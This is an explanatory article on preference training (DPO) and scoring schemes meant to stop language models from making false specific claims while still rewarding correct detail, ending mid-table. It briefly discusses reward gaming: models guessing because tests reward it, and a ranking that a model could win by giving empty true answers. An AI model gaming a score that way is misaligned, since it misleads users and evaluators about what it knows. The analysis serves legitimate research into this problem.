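# Training language models to avoid false specific claims while still rewarding correct detail

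## Specific claims, levels of detail and training on preference pairs

A language model writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. If asked for Albert Einstein's date of birth, it will usually give a full date. The date may be right, or the model may have filled in a plausible one because dates usually appear there, and the reader can't tell which from the wording. Such errors often appear in otherwise sound answers, such as the right event with the wrong year or the right trend with a made-up percentage. In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this problem overcommitment, which means making a claim in more detail than the evidence supports.

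Developers can discourage false specific claims by training a model on pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. But this training can also make the model vaguer. If an exact date is sometimes penalised and "the nineteenth century" never is, training favours the century, even where the model had the exact date right. To reward true detail while penalising false detail, developers need terms for levels of detail and an understanding of what training on pairs optimises.

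A specific claim is an assertion that rules out many alternatives by giving an exact day, number, name or place. Granularity is how fine or coarse an answer is. A day is finer than a year, and a city is finer than a country.

### A ladder of answers

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, use Einstein's birth date to illustrate a model whose sampled answers disagree about the day and month but all fall in 1879. The true date can be given at several levels of detail. The last column below shows made-up probabilities for a model that is fairly sure of the year but unsure of the day.

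| Answer | Days it leaves open | Chance of being right (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 1 | 0.40 |
| March 1879 | 31 | 0.55 |
| 1879 | 365 | 0.90 |
| The 1870s | 3,652 | 0.94 |
| The nineteenth century | 36,524 | 0.99 |

Each answer on the ladder implies the coarser ones below it. For example, anyone born on 14 March 1879 was born in March 1879, and therefore in 1879. Coarsening here means replacing a claim with a broader one that it implies. The broader claim is true whenever the original is, and can also be true when the original is false, so coarsening can make an answer more likely to be right but never less.

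Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, formally define an output *y* as correct exactly when the true answer belongs to the set of all statements that entail *y*. For example, Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is a correct answer to where he was born, because the full address entails it. A vaguer output is entailed by a larger set of statements, so the truth is more likely to be among them. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, reach the same structure using the philosophical concept of possible worlds, where a less precise claim commits the speaker to a larger set of ways the world might be.

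Removing one level of detail may not be enough to make a false answer true. Ellinger and Groh print some answers from Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models they tested. Asked when the film director David Lean died, the untrained version gave 20 April 1991. He died on 16 April, so dropping the day would have made the answer correct. For the birth of the chemist Harold Urey, it gave 29 January 1898, but the correct date is 29 April 1893. Both the month and the year are wrong, so the answer becomes true only when it is reduced to the decade, the 1890s.

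A wrong date often contains the correct year. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT when the economist Mark Bils was born and got three wrong dates in the correct year: 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Ellinger and Groh found a similar pattern on a larger scale, using birth and death dates of prominent people. When they shortened the dates given by a small model, Ministral 3 3B, to just the year, the share of correct answers rose from 38.36% to 74.53%.

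Informativeness is how much a correct answer narrows down the possibilities, and less specific answers have less of it. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) estimate it by counting how many entries in Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, fit an answer. Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 135,340 were born in England and 20,313 in London, so replacing "born in London" with "born in England" leaves nearly seven times as many candidates. How much credit a correct year should get compared with a correct exact date is a separate question, and scoring schemes differ on it.

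Real ladders are less tidy than the one in the table, because a coarser answer does not always follow from the original alone. Ellinger and Groh's date-reading software also derives "spring 1879" from Einstein's date of birth, 14 March 1879. This is correct if spring starts on 1 March, as it does for meteorologists in the northern hemisphere, but not on the astronomical calendar, where spring starts about a week later. For places, someone has to supply the fact that Munich is in Bavaria before "Bavaria" can count as a coarser answer. If a language model writes the coarser versions, it may produce one that the original does not imply. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts cannot rule this out, so they rely on statistical tests against held-out questions.

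A sentence can also vary in detail in two ways at once. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) generalizes "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" in stages to "A sportsman was born in the United States", with the place and the person becoming less specific separately.

### Coarsening, hedging and abstention

Suppose a model has good evidence that an event happened in 1879 but is only guessing that the day was 10 March. It could answer "1879" (coarsening), "probably 10 March 1879" (hedging) or "I don't know" (abstention).

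Coarsening replaces a claim with a less specific one that is more likely to be true, whereas hedging keeps the claim and adds a warning. Einstein was not born on 10 March, and adding "probably" does not correct the date. The warning is of some use to the reader, but Ellinger and Groh point out that it leaves unclear whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year. Jiang and colleagues add that "likely" and "I guess" have no agreed probability. Even "an 80% chance" is ambiguous, since it could describe how sure the model is without describing how often such answers are right. It is also unclear how a program that takes the answer as input should treat an uncertain assertion differently. Coarsening and hedging can be combined, as in "probably 1879", which attaches the doubt to a broader claim.

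A model that abstains makes no claim. Formal work treats abstention as the coarsest possible answer. Jiang and colleagues treat it as a commitment to the set of all possible worlds, and Goren and colleagues end every sequence of coarser claims with a statement that carries no information. This is mathematically convenient, but in training it still helps to distinguish "I don't know" from a very coarse answer. An answer such as "the nineteenth century" can be wrong and can be useful, and a model can learn to abstain without learning to give the century.

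The differences matter more in long answers, which contain many claims. Goren and colleagues use the example "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model might have low confidence in the day and high confidence in everything else. Refusing to answer would omit her nationality, profession and birth year. Deleting the date would keep her nationality and profession, and replacing it with the less specific "born in 1897" would also keep the year.

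How much this helps in practice depends on the text. Huang and colleagues compared the options on drafts by GPT-5.4, using 2,280 prompts from LongFact, a benchmark of questions that need long factual answers. The drafts contained 11,705 claims, and the evidence supported 92.3% of them. A rule that accepted or refused whole answers kept 7,365 claims. Deleting doubtful claims one at a time kept 10,823, with 98.8% supported. A rule that could also coarsen a claim kept 11,085, with 98.7% supported. Their score for retained detail counts a coarse claim as 0.6 of a fine one, and the published totals imply that only about 260 claims survived in coarser form. Most of the advantage over refusing whole answers therefore came from judging claims separately, and coarsening kept roughly another 2% of claims.

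That gain is modest, but the drafts had few unsupported claims to begin with. Goren and colleagues found a larger gain for biographies written by five models. When they made doubtful claims less specific instead of removing them, the error rate was about 21% lower, averaged over the range of detail retained.

### Cases that strain the distinctions

**A longer answer is not always more specific.** "It was in the year 1879 that Albert Einstein came into the world" has more words than "1879" but gives the same information about the date. Ellinger and colleagues compare "The skateboarder won the competition" with a version that adds "and set a new record". The longer sentence conveys more, but "skateboarder" and "competition" are no more specific than before. The addition is best read as a second claim, which can be true or false by itself, while the first claim stays at the same level of detail.

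Length is an inconsistent guide to granularity. Ellinger and colleagues used word count to order short answers from fine to coarse and got 50.49% of pairs right, which is about chance. For full-sentence answers, Ellinger and Groh found that length was somewhat informative and agreed with human judgments somewhat better than a purpose-built granularity measure did. A rater who judges detail by length will therefore sometimes be right, but will also reward padding.

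"Either 14 or 15 March 1879" is a coarsening by the definition above, although it looks like a hedge, because "14 March 1879" implies it and it leaves two days open instead of one. It falls between the day and month rungs of the ladder. Other pairs of alternatives fit the ladder less well. "1879 or 1955" is coarser than "1879", but it neither implies "the 1870s" nor follows from it.

Jiang and colleagues' set-based approach easily handles answers that list conflicting alternatives, because any collection of alternatives can form a set. However, they prefer sets that are easy to describe. For example, if a model's most frequent answer for the date of Brexit is 2020, they add 2019 to the set before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often than 2019. Ellinger and Groh's evaluation depends on fixed levels of detail, so they mark conflicting alternatives as impossible to score, which they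 acknowledge discards useful partial information.

**A reference source may not record a true detail.** If a database lists Einstein's birth only as "1879", a checker using it cannot confirm the day in the correct answer "14 March 1879". Ellinger and Groh score such answers as incorrect because nobody can verify the extra detail from the reference, and they list this as a limitation of their study. The fact-checking program of Goren and colleagues gives the same label to claims that the evidence refutes and claims for which it finds no evidence.

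So "false" and "unsupported" need to stay separate. Whether a detail is true is also separate from whether the model had any grounds for it, since a guess at the day can be correct by luck. If a checker marks unrecorded details as errors, training on its labels will penalise some true details, most often those about obscure subjects, where records are sparse.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

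A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For the prompt "When was Einstein born?", the chosen response might be "Einstein was born in 1879" and the rejected one "Einstein was born on 10 March 1879". The marks can come from people, another model or a fact-checker.

To learn from such marks one needs a model of how they arise. The usual choice is one that the statisticians R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$. If two responses to the same prompt have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

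$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A reward that is higher by 1 gives a probability of about 0.73, and one that is higher by 3 gives about 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, because the formula uses only their difference.

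For several years, the standard way to use this model had two stages. Developers fitted a separate reward model to the human choices, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that doesn't need a separate reward model. Much of the later work on penalising false detail builds on DPO.

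### The DPO loss

The derivation begins from the older objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from a reference model. The reference model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the language model from before preference training. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets the price of moving away from it. For any given reward, the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn that relation around and solve for the reward:

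$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the best model assigns to the whole response $y$ given the prompt $x$, and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it requires summing over every possible response. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels in the difference between their rewards.

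What remains is the implicit reward, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, it gives the loss for a single pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

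Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\theta$ is its set of adjustable parameters, $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one. Logarithms are natural. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that, after some training, the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one. The chosen response is then about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and the rejected response about 0.37 times as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the scaled gap is 0.3. The logistic function of 0.3 is about 0.574, and the loss is about 0.55. Before training, the two models were identical, so both log-ratios were 0 and the loss was about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.5$, the same log-ratios would give a gap of 1.5 and a loss of about 0.20. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller departure from the reference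 model is enough to reach the same loss.

Each training step combines an update that raises the log-probability of the chosen response with one that lowers that of the rejected response. Both updates act on the same parameters, so a step that widens the gap between the two responses can still make the chosen one less likely. Both are scaled by beta times $\sigma(\text{rejected reward} - \text{chosen reward})$. The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.43 in the worked example, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen reward rises further above the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weighting can make the model's output degenerate.

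"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on film-review sentiment, summaries of Reddit posts and dialogue, using models of up to 6 billion parameters. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the standard reinforcement-learning method. These are good results for matching preferences, but none of the experiments measured whether a date or a name in the output was true.

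The formula also has no term for truth. The loss depends on the label and on four probabilities, which enter only through the difference between two log-ratios. Log-ratios of +2 and −1 give a loss of 0.55, as do 0 and −3, and −5 and −8, even though in the last case the chosen response has become about 150 times less probable than it was.

Each of those probabilities is also for a whole response. If the rejected answer is "Einstein was born in Ulm on 10 March 1879", the town, month and year are correct and only the day is wrong, but one label covers the entire string. The label also doesn't record the size of the error, so a rejected answer that misses Einstein's birthday by a day enters the loss in the same form as one that misses it by a century.

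## Why ordinary preference training can reward false detail

Because the DPO loss has no term for truth, training penalises a false date only if whoever labels the pair marks it down. A common argument holds that labellers often do the opposite:

- Human raters and automated judges favour answers that sound specific and confident.
- They often cannot check the detail.
- Preference training makes whatever they favour more likely.
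- So preference training increases unsupported detail.

Suppose a rater compares an exact birth date with the bare year, and the exact date has a 40% chance of being right, as in the illustrative ladder of answers for Einstein. The rater spots one in five false dates and prefers the year in those cases, but otherwise always prefers the exact date. The exact date wins 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 88% of comparisons, although it is false 60% of the time. The rater would have to spot about 83% of false dates for the year to win half the comparisons. On these labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit reward of the exact date exceeds that of the year by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

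The result depends on how much the rater likes exactness. If the rater chose the exact date over the year only 39% of the time when nothing looked wrong, the year would win most comparisons even if nobody checked anything, and training would push the model towards vagueness.

### Do judges favour specific answers?

Writers sometimes take for granted that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), for example, relies on a citation for this claim. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured several related biases, and one of their results points the other way.

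The researchers studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, they used 100 questions. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question to add more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared these two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting were present in both. Four reward models trained on the same preference data scored the pairs, and three general-purpose models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also judged them. Three people voted on each pair, and the majority counted as the human preference.

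The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models therefore favored the plainer version only slightly, while people clearly disliked both padding and jargon.

The reward models chose the vaguer answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of them. The general-purpose judges also chose vague answers more often than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove false, so raters may have penalised them less in the data used to train reward models. If so, raters do catch some false details, which gives vague answers an advantage.

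Judges that chose the vague version in this comparison may have been rewarding broad coverage. The questions were about research on language processing, and the instructions for the vague version called for an overview of many aspects of the topic, while the specific version went deeper into one. The result therefore does not show that judges would prefer "1879" to "14 March 1879". The three people who labelled these pairs also wrote the study, and the comparison did not test whether the details in either version were true.

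The researchers reduced the bias by giving the reward models 1,000 extra training pairs in which a deliberately vague answer lost. The models' rate of choosing vague answers fell by about 30 percentage points. But those pairs teach a reward model to penalise vagueness whether or not the concrete alternative is true, so this correction, used alone, could make false detail more rewarding. Judges may also prefer detail in other settings. The paper's survey of earlier work lists a "concreteness bias" that Park and colleagues reported in 2024.

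### Can judges check the detail?

The way researchers collect judgments gives some reason to doubt that judges catch false details. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid crowd workers $1 for a task lasting three or four minutes to judge four of the five features. They did not use crowd workers for the fifth, vagueness, because the questions often required specialist knowledge. The automated judges received only the question and the two answers, so they had no source to check claims against. These conditions make checking difficult, but the study did not measure how many false details the judges missed.

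Doctors should be better than other raters at spotting errors in medical answers. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 736 clinicians on answers from 13 language models. The clinicians chose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. They also rated the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness.

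Elhassan and colleagues compared clinicians' votes with their ratings in about 5,160 cases. The clinicians rated their chosen answer less accurate than the rejected one in 2.1% of votes and more harmful in 4.0%. They rated it no more accurate in 39.0% and no safer in 46.0%. The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

Their figures also support a milder reading, because "no more accurate" includes ties, and two sound answers can easily tie on a five-point scale. The chosen answer had the higher accuracy rating in 61.0% of votes, the same rating in 36.9% and a lower one in 2.1%. When a clinician rated the two answers differently for accuracy, the vote agreed with the rating about 97% of the time. That figure may be too high, since the same person gave the vote and the ratings and may have made them match. The ratings are also opinions, so neither they nor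 the vote would reflect an error that the clinician missed.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested which features predicted the votes. A statistical model using only accuracy and harmlessness had a fit of 0.551, where 0 means no better than chance. One using only length, clarity and completeness had a fit of 0.588. The researchers express this as 48.3% and 51.6% of the explained preference and call the larger share a surface signal. But a model using all the features reached only 0.731, so the two groups overlap heavily. Clear, complete answers were often also accurate, and completeness is itself a merit in medical advice.

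The results for length are more consistent with the worry about checking. Preferred answers tended to be longer. Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred were generally also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.62. Among longer answers, the correlation was 0.01, and clinicians gave failing accuracy ratings about twice as often (50% compared with 24%). Perhaps errors are harder to weigh when an answer contains many claims. However, different models answered different cases, and some received more of the difficult cases that required reading images, which could also explain the pattern.

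### How much of the problem comes earlier?

If a model already favours false specifics after pretraining, the first stage of learning from ordinary text, the judges cannot be the whole explanation.

In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested this with Pythia, a family of models pretrained on a public text collection, The Pile, and given no further training. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation needs but assert only what they have grounds for. When they are unsure of a specific fact, they can retreat to a more general one.

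The researchers started with facts such as where a person was born or who owns a product. To imitate unfamiliar subjects, they replaced the real names with invented ones. In samples they checked, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in The Pile, depending on the kind of fact, and the median invented name appeared between zero and two times. For sentences such as "Allan Peiper was born in", they then compared a generic but correct ending, such as "a region in his country", with a specific but wrong one.

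The measure was surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to a text, so more likely text has lower surprisal. The smallest models, starting at 70 million parameters, had lower surprisal on the correct generic endings. Larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, had lower surprisal on the incorrect specific endings, for both real and invented names. The preference for specific endings also grew when the prompt contained more background about the subject.

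Srinivas and colleagues suggest that small models store rare names poorly, while larger ones reproduce the specific style of encyclopedias and news reports. A longer prompt may make a specific answer seem better supported than it is, especially since the background for an invented person reused much of the wording about a real one. The models' internal activations did contain some information about familiarity, and a simple classifier using them could separate real names from invented ones. It scored above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for models with more than 2 billion parameters.

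This is good evidence that the tendency can arise without preference training, but the size of the effect depends on the generic endings the study used. One example ends "was born in" with "his hometown", which few writers would do. A model may give that ending a low probability because the phrasing is odd, and might still give "Australia" a high one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mathematical reason to expect false specifics after pretraining, even if every sentence in the training text is true. ("Hallucination" is the usual term for a plausible false statement by a model.) Their proof turns a language model into a classifier. It treats a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They then show that

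$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} \;-\; \delta.$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. For birthdays, $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is small because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures one kind of mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. A classifier cannot recognise a stranger's birthday it has not seen, so the misclassification rate is high for such facts, and the error rate must therefore be high too.

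For facts with no pattern to learn, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because we can estimate how many facts never appeared from the number that appeared only once.

The theorem covers models that closely match their training text, so it does not apply to a model that always answers "I don't know". Its treatment of birthdays also allows only one correct date, many wrong dates and "I don't know" as answers to each question, with no coarser answer such as the year. It therefore explains why a pretrained model invents dates, but not why the model gives a date when it could have given the year.

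### What alignment did to false claims in FLAME

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then on preferences. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured false claims at each stage. It used Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, so its numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

The researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,200 instructions with answers written by people. For DPO, the fine-tuned model wrote several answers to each instruction in another set and scored them itself, and those scores determined which answers were chosen and rejected. Because the same model wrote and judged the answers, the judging added no knowledge. The researchers then asked for biographies of 183 people, and an automatic checker split each biography into short factual claims and looked for support in reference text.

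| Stage | Claims accepted per biography | Claims rejected per biography | Average share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, with five examples in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |

DPO added 8.2 rejected claims and 3.5 accepted ones per biography, and the biographies grew about 22% longer. On a separate test of general helpfulness, an automated judge preferred the DPO model's answers to the fine-tuned model's 73% of the time. We would expect both more false claims and a higher preference rate if ordinary preference training can reward false detail.

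But supervised fine-tuning had already added 13.3 rejected claims, more than DPO did. About 70% of the extra claims at each step were rejected, so the detail DPO added was no less reliable than the detail fine-tuning added. The comparison with the pretrained model is rough because the examples in its prompt influenced how much it wrote.

The result also varied with the task. On 241 factual questions from the helpfulness test, DPO raised the average share of accepted claims from 38.6% to 41.6%, but rejected claims also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer. On another set of 141 prompts, DPO added 6.9 accepted claims and only 1.0 rejected claim per answer.

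The result of a smaller experiment with Llama 2 7B is harder to blame on judges. Lin and colleagues built preference pairs of biographies written by the same model, which had access to retrieved documents when writing the chosen answers but not the rejected ones. In the chosen answers, 55.4% of claims were accepted, compared with 39.1% in the rejected answers. Yet DPO on these pairs lowered the trained model's own share of accepted claims from 35.7% to 23.5% and raised the number of rejected claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. The researchers think this happened because the chosen answers contained facts the model had never learned. It could copy their level of detail but had no way of knowing the corresponding facts for other people.

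Labels that favour the more accurate answer can still teach a model to make up details. When the researchers instead used pairs of the model's own answers, ranked by the same accuracy score, the trained model's score rose from 37.9% to 41.6%. In the 70B experiment, DPO using only pairs ranked for accuracy reduced rejected claims from 26.8 to 23.9 per biography, but it also reduced accepted claims from 21.1 to 19.8.

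### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare finished models using standard tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that these tests favour guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess at a date has a 40% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.4, while abstaining scores 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. A less specific answer may not help either. They contrast the bluff "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which would earn nothing from a marker who accepts only the exact date.

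Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit. One remedy is to subtract points for errors. If a wrong answer loses three points, a guess that is 40% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, which is worse than the zero for abstaining. Guessing is then better only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right.

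The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model would do if its training aimed at the test score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that the incentive also affects comparisons between real models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still scored slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often abstained and made far fewer errors.

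They also tried a simple way to reduce errors in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question and gave credit for abstaining, every model scored better with the consistency check.

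The experiment does not show that developers have rejected such methods because of test scores. Test scores could influence preference training, for example when a developer chooses between two sets of preference pairs, but they could also have an influence elsewhere. According to the 2026 article itself, many alignment methods have reduced hallucination.

### Which parts of the argument hold up

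The best-supported claim is that training amplifies what the labels or rewards favour. This follows from the loss, and the FLAME results show it in practice. The same effect can encourage a model to admit ignorance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which the model earned some reward for answering "I don't know". Moderate rewards for this answer significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

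Hurried crowd workers and automated judges without sources plausibly cannot check detail, but the evidence is indirect. Clinicians' votes rarely contradicted their own accuracy ratings, and nobody compared those ratings with an independent record of the errors.

The weakest part of this argument is the claim that judges favour specific answers. Judges have been found to prefer longer answers, but a longer answer isn't necessarily more specific. In the one comparison that varied vagueness directly, reward models favoured the vaguer answers. A better test would show judges three versions of the same answer, one with the correct exact date, one with a false exact date and one with only the correct year, and count how often each version won.

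False detail can increase during training even without such a preference. Pretrained models already tend to complete text with specific details, and human-written examples and accurate chosen answers can teach a model to write in more detail than its knowledge supports. Better judges would therefore solve only part of the problem. The training answers also need to suit what the model knows.

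## How true detail, vaguer answers and false detail should be ranked

Anyone who marks one answer as chosen and another as rejected needs a rule for when one is vague and the other may be false. The usual rule ranks a correct specific answer first, a correct but vaguer answer second, an abstention third and a wrong answer last. For Einstein's date of birth, the order from best to worst is "14 March 1879", "1879", "I don't know" and "10 March 1879". Ellinger and Groh use this order to compare two models' answers, and they record no winner when both are wrong.

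Ranking true detail above vaguer answers, and vaguer answers above false detail, depends at each step on a judgment about what readers need. These judgments are less certain than the common-sense order makes them seem.

### Doubts about each step

A more specific true answer is not always more useful. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) use the example of Barack Obama's birthplace, which a model could give as the United States, Honolulu or the Kapiolani Medical Center for Women & Children. They assume that the most informative correct answer is best, but acknowledge that other users or applications may call for a different preference. Someone who only wants to know whether Obama was born in the United States doesn't need the hospital's name, and each extra detail is another chance for the model to be wrong.

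Ranking coarse truths above abstentions is a problem when the truths are empty. Ellinger and Groh tested this on questions about authors, spouses, owners and record labels. They wrote one fixed sentence for each type of question, such as "*Henriade* was written by an author", and compared it with real answers from four models, each before and after training to adjust its level of detail. The fixed sentence is always true but uninformative, yet it won more comparisons than it lost against each of the eight versions. The best version, a trained Qwen3.5-9B, beat the fixed sentence on 32.8% of questions and lost to it on 48.1%. Always answering "I don't know" would have beaten six of the eight.

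These results partly reflect how often small models get such questions wrong. They also show a weakness in the ranking, since a model trained only to win these comparisons could do well by never naming anyone. The simplest fix is to rank a true but uninformative answer equal to an abstention. Arguably it should rank even lower, because "I don't know" at least tells the reader to look elsewhere.

That repair needs a way to identify empty answers. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could produce it from the question with the name blanked out. For example, "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was [X] born?" They checked a sample of their machine-written coarse answers by hand, and 6% of the examples failed this test, including one that gave "a music label" as the answer to which music label represents a singer.

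Their test doesn't detect answers that a reader could guess from the name. Yona and colleagues note that "Russia" is a fair guess at the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, but the right city is much harder to guess. Coarse answers therefore get more credit for lucky guesses than fine ones do. When asked who wrote *Henriade*, one of Ellinger and Groh's trained models replied "a French author", while the untrained version had wrongly named Jean Racine. Voltaire wrote it, so the trained model's answer is true and rules out most writers, but the model might have guessed it from the title alone.

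Most people would agree that abstaining is usually better than being wrong, because a wrong answer can mislead. It is harder to say how much better, and a ranking can't show this. If a model has a 90% chance of being right, whether it should answer depends on how many correct answers a reader would give up to avoid one error.

The bottom rank also groups all errors together. For Einstein's date of birth, "10 March 1879" is four days off but has the right year, while "the eighteenth century" is off by more than 78 years. Only the second error matters to a reader who wants to place Einstein in history. The first is worse for a reader filling in a form, who may assume the exact date was checked and copy it, but wouldn't enter a century. Which error is worse depends on the use, so giving both the same penalty is a simplification that will sometimes be badly wrong.

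### Scoring detail by level or by uncertainty removed

Scores can express what an order can't, namely how much a step in detail is worth compared with the risk of an error. Yona and colleagues introduced one scheme, GRANOLA (short for "granularity of labels"), for testing models. Each question comes with a list of correct answers from fine to coarse. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, level 1 is the Barbican Centre, level 2 could be London and level 3 the UK. An answer that matches level $i$ scores

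$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}.$$

$\lambda$ sets how fast the credit decays. At $\lambda = 0.69$, each step down halves the credit, so the three answers score 1, 0.5 and 0.25. When $\lambda$ is near 0, all correct answers score almost the same. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0.

On informativeness alone, as on most standard tests, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Yona and colleagues account for errors by separately reporting accuracy, the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. That is reasonable for a test that people read, because they can weigh the two numbers themselves. But a training reward must be a single number, and informativeness would be a poor choice for it.

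Another weakness of counting levels is that the credit depends on how many levels someone wrote down. If credit halves at each step, the year of birth earns 0.25 on a list of day, month and year, but 0.5 if the list leaves out the month. The order of the list can also be wrong. For the owner of a stadium, the GRANOLA data puts "a public university" ahead of "a public university in Utah", so the vaguer answer earns more. Yona and colleagues found errors of this kind in 9% of the examples they checked.

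Ellinger and Groh instead measure how much uncertainty an answer removes. For dates, they start from a window of 1,000 years and treat one day as the finest possible answer. The credit for a correct answer at level $\ell$ is

$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega(\ell)\right)}{\log\left(\Omega_{\text{prior}}/\Omega^{\star}\right)}.$$

Here $\Omega_{\text{prior}}$ is the 1,000-year window, $\Omega(\ell)$ is the length of time the answer leaves open, and $\Omega^{\star}$ is one day. A year narrows the window by a factor of 1,000 and a day by a factor of 365,000, so a correct year scores log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.54. An abstention scores 0 and any wrong answer scores −1. An answer with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected utility of $pG - (1-p)$.

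The table below applies this to a model with high confidence in the year and lower confidence in the day. The chances are illustrative, and the last column shows what would happen if errors were not penalized.

| Answer | Credit if right | Chance of being right | Expected utility, errors −1 | Expected utility, errors 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Month | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
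| Year | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Decade | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

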